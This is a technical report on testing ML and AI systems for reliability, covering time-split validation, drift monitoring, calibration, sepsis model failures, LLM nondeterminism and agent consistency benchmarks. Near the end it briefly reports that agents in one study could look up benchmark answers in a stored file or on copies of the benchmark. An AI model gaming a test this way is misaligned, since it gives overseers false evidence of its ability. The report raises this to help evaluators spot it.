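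Every case of this kind still requires some judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, hold that people can rarely assert a reliability claim with certainty, and they expect expert judgement to remain important. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a model's failure rate is below 1%, and can say nothing about the other 5%. At worst, the model always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance that it fails on the next case could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Most of that comes from the expert's doubt, so tightening the claim to 0.1% would lower it only to about 5% unless the expert also became more confident.

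### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply test cases much faster than real-world use, and it is particularly good at exposing a bad system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. The system had only six of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also discovered previously unknown dangerous situations. A system that performs this badly can be rejected without millions of miles of testing.

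Using simulation to show that a system is good enough requires stronger assumptions. Looking back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. That leaves doubt about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of telling whether each output was correct. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle overlooks a whole class of failures, a billion runs with no detected failure won't remove that doubt. They add that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it, and that readers are wrong to credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

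The loan model can be tested much faster than it is used, because running it takes almost no computing time. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing for their one-in-a-billion requirement would take over a million years on a single system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years on a system that receives one input a day, if each test lasts a tenth of a second. A bank decides on a few hundred applications a day, and its computer can score thousands in a second. The right answer for a forbidden application is known at once, and the bank can run 30,000 such tests in an afternoon.

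For defaults, however, the oracle is a year of repayments. The bank could write a program that imitates its 20,000 past borrowers and generates 10 million new ones, each with a simulated outcome. The statistical error would almost vanish, but the outcomes would still depend entirely on the 20,000 records and the programmers' assumptions. If construction workers are about to become riskier borrowers and neither the records nor the assumptions reflect this, the simulation will understate their defaults, however many applicants it generates.

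## Testing whether accuracy holds over time

The bank's reliability pass mark applies to every quarter in which it uses the model, including those still to come. Its 20,000 test records provide little evidence of how accurate the model will be in future quarters, because the bank drew them at random from the same years as the training records. A better test is to train the model only on earlier records and then score it on later ones.

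### Why a random split is too optimistic

A random split can put near-copies of the test cases into the training data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using about 3.88 million records of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker's fuel use, taken one second apart. If the record for one second is in the test set, the records for the seconds before and after are probably in the training set. The ship burns almost the same amount of fuel in all three seconds, so a model can score well by interpolating between the neighbouring records.

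Chittamuru and colleagues scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. Random Forest and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.99 and 0.98 on a random split. When trained on the earlier records and tested on the later ones, they scored −0.36 and −0.10, which is worse than predicting the average. Simple linear models scored higher on this test than on the random split, and they beat the tree models. The random split had therefore overstated the accuracy of the tree models and wrongly ranked them above the linear ones.

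Loan records leak information between training and test data in a similar way, though they are further apart in time. If a factory closes in March, some of its workers will be in the bank's training records and others in its test records. The model can learn from the first group that people with this employer and postcode default, which improves its test score on the second group. When the bank uses the model to assess new loans, it won't have records of defaults caused by future closures.

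Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, found that researchers often can't run the stricter test. Of the sound datasets they examined in common benchmarks, 53 probably changed over time, but only 15 came with the dates needed to split them by time. They assembled eight industrial datasets with dates, including one on loan defaults, and found that splitting by time changed which methods ranked best and, for example, shrank XGBoost's lead.

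*Beyond IID* (2026) recommends choosing the split that best mirrors the real application. A model that decides on future applicants needs a split by time, but a random split is still right for some jobs. If the bank wanted to fill in missing outcomes in an old archive, those cases would come from the same pool as the training cases, and a split by time would understate the model's accuracy.

### Testing on later periods

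Suppose that it is January 2026 and the bank wants to know how its model ages. It can proceed as follows.

1. Pick a past date and train only on what the bank knew then. At the end of 2022 it knew the one-year outcomes of loans granted up to the end of 2021, so it trains on loans from 2019 to 2021. Loans from 2022 stay out of the test, because the bank couldn't have had this model while it was granting them.
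2. Freeze everything, including the cut-off, the coding of each field and the rule for filling in blanks. If the bank replaces a missing income with the average income over all years, information from the future has leaked into the model.
3. Score the loans from each later quarter separately. By January 2026 the bank knows the outcomes for all eight quarters of 2023 and 2024.
4. Plot the results against the model's age.
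5. Repeat the exercise from other starting dates. If late 2024 was simply a bad time for borrowers, a model trained on newer loans will do badly then too. If only the older model does badly, its age is the likelier cause.

In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, Al-Shakhshir, Kier and colleagues (2026) used a compact version of the last step. They trained on one month of data and tested on the next, then trained on the first two months and tested on the third, and so on.

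Besides the error rate, the plot should show at least how well the model ranks borrowers and how well it is calibrated. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities of default match how often borrowers default. Here is what the bank might find if the model would have approved 2,000 loans in each quarter.

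| Loans granted in | Default rate among approved | Average risk the model stated for them | AUROC, all loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.88 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.88 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.87 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.87 |

The default rate is below 4% in every quarter, even when the bank requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below 4%. The AUROC barely changes. But the default rate has risen by about 0.17 percentage points a quarter while the model's predicted risk has stayed the same. With more than 65 defaults in 2,000 (3.25%), the bank could no longer meet the 95% confidence requirement. If the trend continued, the default rate would pass that threshold in the first quarter of 2025, before the bank could release the model. An average over all eight quarters would have hidden the rise.

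The bank can lose money even if the ranking stays stable, because it applies its cut-off of about 9% to the predicted probabilities. Suppose a recession doubles every applicant's odds of default. The order of applicants stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But an applicant with a predicted risk of 5% now has a true risk of about 9.5%, above the cut-off. The bank would go on approving everyone with a predicted risk between 4.8% and 9.1%, and lose money on them on average.

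Once a model has passed on old data, the bank can run it silently, so that it scores applicants while the existing process still makes the decisions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run at Mass General Brigham, a group of American hospitals. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospitals trained it on about 250,000 patient visits from early 2023, then left it unchanged. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy week by week over 198,494 visits and detected no drift, although less than six months is too short to reveal a slow decline in accuracy.

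A silent run catches problems that tests on old records miss, such as a live data feed that codes a blank income as zero. The bank can see these problems within days, but it still has to wait a year to see which borrowers default.

### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

When accuracy falls, the remedy depends on what changed. A joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y can be written in two ways:

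P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) describes prior probability shift, in addition to covariate shift in P(x) and concept shift in P(y | x). Prior probability shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of the outcome. In its pure form, the outcome becomes rarer or more common, but the people who have it look the same as before, so P(x | y) stays fixed.

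Prior probability shift can ruin a model's alarms without touching the two figures that hospitals most often quote. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone. Take a model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1,000 patients of whom 10% are ill. The model flags 80 of the 100 ill patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones, so 80 of its 125 alarms are correct, or 64%. Now suppose only 2% are ill. The model flags 16 of the 20 ill patients and 49 of the 980 healthy ones, so 16 of 65 alarms are correct, or about 25%. In general,

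share of correct alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same in the two cases because each depends only on P(x | y), but a nurse who answers the alarms would notice a large difference. The model's stated probabilities would also be far too high. A patient for whom a predicted risk of 50% was correct before the change would have an actual risk of about 16% after it.

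In practice, several kinds of change usually happen at once. Al-Shakhshir and colleagues studied a call centre that reorganised its work in 2023, and the share of callers who hung up before reaching an agent fell from 8.7% to 2.8%. Models they had trained before the reorganisation, using only the time of the call and the type of service requested, scored an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38 after it. A lower frequency of hang-ups can't by itself push the AUROC below 0.5. The relation between inputs and outcome must have changed too, so that the kinds of call once more likely to end in a hang-up were now less likely to than others. Adding recent waiting times and staffing levels as inputs raised the AUROC after the reorganisation to 0.715, probably because long queues make people hang up however the centre is organised.

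A model's performance can fall because record-keeping changes, even if the world does not. Fernández-Narro examined intensive-care records from a Boston hospital covering 2008 to 2019 and found two distinct periods, before and after a new edition of the international system of diagnosis codes. The new edition raised the number of available codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. Models that predicted deaths performed worse when trained on one period and tested on the other, even though Fernández-Narro had grouped the codes into broad chapters to reduce the effect of the change. The bank could make its own model less accurate in the same way by redesigning the list of occupations on its form.

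### What drift statistics can detect

Lenders often monitor their inputs with the population stability index (PSI). They sort applicants into groups, such as income bands, and compare the share in each group now (aᵢ) with its share in the training data (eᵢ):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

If half of the bank's training applicants rented their homes and half owned them, and the split is now 60/40, the index is 0.1 × ln(1.2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 is a major shift.

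Those thresholds don't depend on the number of applicants. With ten equal groups and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) shows that the index is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, and uses this result to turn the index into a statistical test with known error rates. According to the same paper, one small group can dominate the total. A group that grows from 0.1% to 2% of applicants adds 0.057 to the index, more than the whole shift from a 50/50 split to 60/40.

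A larger weakness is that the index doesn't measure outcomes. Suppose half of all applicants work in offices and half in construction. Office workers default 2% of the time and construction workers 12%, so the model approves the office workers and refuses the rest. The next year the two rates swap. The mix of applicants hasn't changed, so the index is zero. The default rate across all applicants is still 7%, so a check on outcome frequency wouldn't detect the change either. But the default rate among approved loans has risen from 2% to 12%, three times the pass mark.

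*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a debt-collection model that may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for the same people to pay. According to the review, stability measures are still useful as an early sign that the model's probabilities may no longer fit. A high index gives the bank a reason to investigate, but a low one is weak evidence that the model still works.

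### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The bank relies on input statistics partly because defaults take time to appear. The one-year outcome of a loan granted in January 2027 is known in January 2028, and the figures for that whole quarter's loans are complete only at the end of March. If borrowers became riskier at the start of 2027, the bank could make bad loans for five quarters before it had the first complete result. It can shorten the wait by tracking first missed payments, which show up within weeks. But it should check on old loans how well early missed payments predict defaults, because some borrowers miss a payment after losing a job and others just forget to set up a bank transfer.

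The bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If a whole group of them became safe borrowers, the bank's repayment data would not show it. The test on old loans has a related gap, because it includes only borrowers whom the bank's earlier lending process approved. When the new model would approve someone the earlier process turned away, the bank has no record of how such people repay.

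Statistical methods such as reject inference try to correct for the missing outcomes of refused applicants by estimating them from similar applicants who were accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) concludes that reject inference is difficult and has modest potential to improve a lending model. The study found it more promising to correct the evaluation. Using a corrected estimate of performance to decide how many applicants to accept suggested a profit improvement of about 8%.

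Any such correction rests on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody has observed. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes the "acid test" as a sample with real outcomes for both accepted and refused applicants. To get one, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse. In the bank's test data, 700 of the 1,900 borrowers the model would have refused defaulted, or 37%. If a good loan earns 1 and a default loses 10, lending to 100 such people would cost about 307. Lending to 100 people just above the cut-off, with an average risk of 12%, would cost only about 32. This would show whether the cut-off is in the right place, but not whether the model is right about the people it rates as riskiest. The bank also has to consider that a loan someone can't repay harms the borrower too.

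### How quickly models age

How much accuracy do models actually lose as they get older? Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran one of the broadest experiments. They took 32 datasets and four standard types of model: a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. For each of the 128 combinations they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time they picked a random date t₀, trained on the year before it, and tested the model dT days later. They then divided the later mean squared error by the error at training time:

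E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the combinations. Some models worsened gradually, while others worked well for a year or more and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, so an average would have looked reassuring.

The paper gives no minimum size for what counts as degradation, so the 91% may include small losses alongside large ones, and it doesn't mean that nine in ten models in service become unfit for use. The 32 datasets cover only four subjects: 15 are flight delays at American airports, 11 are share prices, four are waiting times at clinics of one hospital, and two are weather series from one city. All the models predict quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes, and some barely degraded over several years. On one dataset the linear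 model remained accurate while the neural network broke down, so the bank could use this kind of test to choose between candidate models.

Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes and argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift. This claim is too strong if drift means any change in the data. The expected error of a frozen model depends only on the joint distribution of x and y, so it can rise only if that distribution changes. Their results support a more practical claim, that visible drift in the data is a poor predictor of which models will fail.

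The decline in accuracy looks much smaller in intensive care. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, used 107,653 admissions to 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. They trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, the one from 2013 had the highest at 0.881, and the one from 2017 had 0.878. In 1,000 random pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, the 2017 model would assign the higher risk to the patient who died in about 878 pairs, and the 2008 model in about 852. One reason for this surprisingly small difference may be that age, level of consciousness and urine output, the strongest predictors of death in the study, mean much the same in any year.

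Zhao and colleagues got 0.907 with random five-fold cross-validation on all the years together. Part of that gap will be because random splits give optimistic results, but the cross-validated model also had several times as much training data, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

These results are compatible with those of Vela and colleagues because the studies measured different things. AUROC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, and Zhao and colleagues don't report calibration by age of model. Their comparison shows why calibration matters. APACHE IV, the older scoring system the hospitals used, ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but overestimated deaths in Hong Kong throughout the period.

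In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026) found the same kind of failure within months. Their model estimates whether a patient will be very thirsty after surgery. They built it on patients from January 2023 to March 2024, then applied it unchanged to 152 patients from the following five months.

| | Random test set, 278 patients | Later patients, 152 |
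|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Calibration slope (ideal 1) | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 96% |
| Specificity | 81% | 57% |

A slope below 1 means the predicted probabilities are too extreme, and a negative intercept means they are too high on average. The model still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but it raised false alarms for 32 of the 75 patients who weren't very thirsty. Neither the six inputs nor the frequency of thirst had changed significantly, so ordinary drift statistics would probably not have detected the problem. With only 152 patients, the exact size of the problem is uncertain, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope, from 0.45 to 0.79, is well below 1. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities shouldn't be used for clinical decisions until the model has been recalibrated and tested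 again.

### The Epic sepsis models

A well-known failure of a medical prediction model outside its developer's tests had more to do with how the developer had defined success than with time. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.63. It raised alarms in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

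Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to Epic's definition of the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which does not help them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after the intervention.

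In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital group can retrain on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems, and the new one was better at every site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without retraining it locally. The shares of correct alarms below are only roughly comparable because they come from different alarm thresholds.

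| Evaluation | Version | Counted per | AUROC | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | Stay | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 1 | Visit | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2 | Visit | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Visit | 0.85–0.94 | 11% under one definition |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
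| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Single score | 0.62 | 4% |

Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores, so the range in their results comes entirely from the definitions. That range, 0.09, is more than three times the loss from ten years of ageing in Hong Kong. Tuttle and colleagues calculated their two figures from the same hospital stays. For the per-stay figure, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, but the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. For the per-score figure, they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, which is closer to what a nurse answering alarms experiences. A bank that changed its definition of default halfway through a series of quarterly tests could easily mistake the effect of the change for drift, or miss real drift because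 of it.

The sites also needed very different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system in the four-system study needed a threshold score of 14 and another needed 37. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* likewise found that several Epic tools performed worse and more variably in outside tests than the company had reported, and it recommends local validation.

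A model already in use is also harder to test because its alarms can affect the outcomes used to judge it. The four health systems were showing clinicians the second version's alarms during the study. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alarm could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy, but they found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Silent runs avoid the problem because clinicians don't see the alarms.

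### From test results to monitoring limits

A test on past periods covers only the changes that happened in those periods. Anyone testing the call-centre model in April 2023 had four months of data from the old organisation, and no way of splitting that data would have revealed the effects of the coming reorganisation. The bank's eight quarters of data cover one stretch of economic history, so the bank has to test sudden extreme conditions separately. Old data also can't show how applicants will respond to the new model, because the applicants in that data had never encountered it.

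What the test can do is supply limits for monitoring, which the bank should write down before release. From its own results it could set these:

- Defaults: act if more than 65 of 2,000 approved loans default within a year. Beyond that number, the bank can't be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%. For quarters with more or fewer loans, it recalculates the number.
- Calibration: act if defaults exceed 1.5 times the number the model predicted. With 36 predicted defaults, a well-calibrated model would cross this line by chance in fewer than 1% of quarters, if borrowers default independently. In the table above, the old model crosses it in the fourth quarter of 2024, while it still passes on defaults.
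- Early payments: investigate if first missed payments rise above the highest level in any past quarter that later passed.
- Inputs: investigate if the PSI of any field exceeds its normal variation between past quarters.
- Known changes: retest before any change to the application form, the data supplier or the lending rules.

Vela and colleagues treat a model as accurate as long as its error is less than double its error at training time. For the bank, double the original 1.7% default rate is 3.4%, which is already past the first limit. A limit based on what the bank can afford is better than a fixed multiple, because even a 20% rise in a large error could do harm, while doubling a tiny one may be harmless.

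The approval also needs an end date. The newest test loans date from three years after the newest training loans, so the bank has no evidence of how the model performs beyond that gap. Loan outcomes take a year to arrive, so the newest training loans are already at least a year old when the bank finishes training the model. The bank can therefore use the model for at most two years before having to retest or replace it.

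## Testing whether language models and agents give the same result twice

The bank's loan model returns the same risk every time it receives the same form, so one run per test case is enough. Systems built on a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, often give different results for the same input. Suppose the bank uses one to read applicants' payslips and fill in the income field on the loan form. The same payslip, uploaded twice within a minute, might produce an income of 2,400 and then 3,400, and the loan model might refuse the first application and approve the second. This is a reliability problem, because the conditions of use are the same both times.

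### Why identical requests can have different results

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The lower the temperature, T, the more probability goes to the token with the highest score. At temperature zero, the software always picks that token, so identical requests should give identical text, but in practice they often don't.

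Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a chip can repeat the same additions in the same order. The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and its size can affect how the chip groups the additions. The bank's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Fixing the random seed makes the random choices repeatable but doesn't remove this effect. Some software gives the same result for any batch, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), providers of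 serving software have begun to adopt it.

The numerical differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when no token is clearly the most probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. One different token can then change the rest of the text, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing from the 16-bit format BF16 to FP16, which keeps more digits, made results 5 to 11 times more stable.

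Agents have more opportunities to go wrong, because they take many steps and each step affects the next. A slightly different search query can lead to a different web page and then to a different answer. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of ruining the task, the agent completes it only 82% of the time.

### Measuring repeated success

Two similar-looking measures describe what happens over k attempts at the same task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the chance of success on a task is p and the attempts are independent, then

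pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A tester calculates these for each task and averages them over all the tasks. The first measure suits a programmer who can generate five solutions, test them all and keep one that works, while the second suits the bank, which uses whatever income figure comes back.

Outcome consistency measures how much the results vary. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

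1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents can both average an 80% success rate in different ways. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
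| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The bank can't tell the two agents apart by running each task once, but they need different remedies. If agent A fails on payslips from certain employers, the bank can exclude those payslips from the operating envelope. Agent B's failures aren't confined to any such group, but the bank could have it read each payslip twice and send the payslip to a clerk whenever the readings differ, which wouldn't help with agent A. Agent B's two readings would both be right 64% of the time and both wrong only 4% of the time.

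In a real test, p is unknown. If a system succeeds in c of n runs, the fraction of groups of k runs that contain only successes gives an unbiased estimate of pass^k:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five successes in six runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

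### The Princeton study of agents

The broadest test of agents along these lines comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They use "reliability" as an umbrella term for four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
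- Robustness, meaning steady accuracy under natural disturbances: how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions. Deloitte would call this stability.
- Predictability: how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, how well it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it does so.

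The overall reliability score is the average of the first three, with safety reported separately.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

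Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, have no user-adjustable temperature setting, so random sampling may also have affected their results. Another language model reworded each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In a separate test, the software made each tool call fail with 20% probability, for example through a timeout or a server error. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

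The table below shows five agents from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, with scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The scores for rewording and tool faults are accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. The last column is the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance.

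| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Rewording | Tool faults | Calibration | Separating successes from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
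| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. This score describes the five runs performed and overstates how well further runs would agree. Agent B, for example, has a true score of 0.36 but would average about 0.49 in a test with five runs. When corrected for this overstatement, the range means that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 8% of the time for the most consistent agent and 28% for the least consistent. Older figures from the study are lower because a mistake in the formula gave a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result. The final version corrects the mistake.

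An agent can score high on consistency by failing most of the time. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents were also better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order, which matters to anyone who has to audit how an agent reached its result.

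Rewording reduced accuracy by between 4% and 24%, depending on the agent, but some rewordings weren't equivalent to the original. For example, one original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while a rewording asks about Paris by name, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. A bank that generates rewordings automatically should have a person check them.

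Tool faults seemed to do less damage, with scores from 0.81 to 1.00 and eight agents at 1.00. The test makes 20% of tool calls fail, but in the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the real software works the same way, an error reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about how agents cope with a tool that stays broken.

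Calibration varied most, from 0.36 to 0.93, and was generally better in newer models. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures didn't improve in the same way. Gemini 3.5 Flash is much better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence is barely better than chance at identifying the tasks it got wrong. A bank couldn't use that confidence to decide which payslips a clerk should check.

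Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This is true of some of their results. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points while the overall reliability score rose from 0.80 to 0.84. But the score rose more from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, from 0.73 to 0.85, which closed almost half of the gap to a perfect score of 1.

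The results also depend heavily on the tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA. There are only 26 airline tasks, so small differences between agents on them mean little. GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.829 and GPT-5.2 had 0.795, but a single task going from a 3–2 split to a unanimous result would change the score by more than the gap between them.

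The study used one agent design for each benchmark, so a different set of tools and instructions around the same model could give different results. It did not test attacks, such as hidden instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The final version fixed a problem with GAIA, where agents had been able to find the answers in a stored file or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer every time would appear very consistent, so anyone running such a test should read some of the logs.

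### Humanity's First Exam

The models in the Princeton study are no longer the newest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models released since July 2026 on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times without tools. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

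| Model | One attempt | Four out of four on one question | 16 out of 16 on a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

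The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on the strictest measure, which requires four correct answers in a row on every question in a family of four. Repeating a single question explains only a small part of the drop, lowering the five models' average from 96.9% to 95.5%. Most of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers on all four questions, because failing one question fails the whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra barely varied between attempts. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It got all 16 right 92.4% of the time because its errors, much like agent A's, were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

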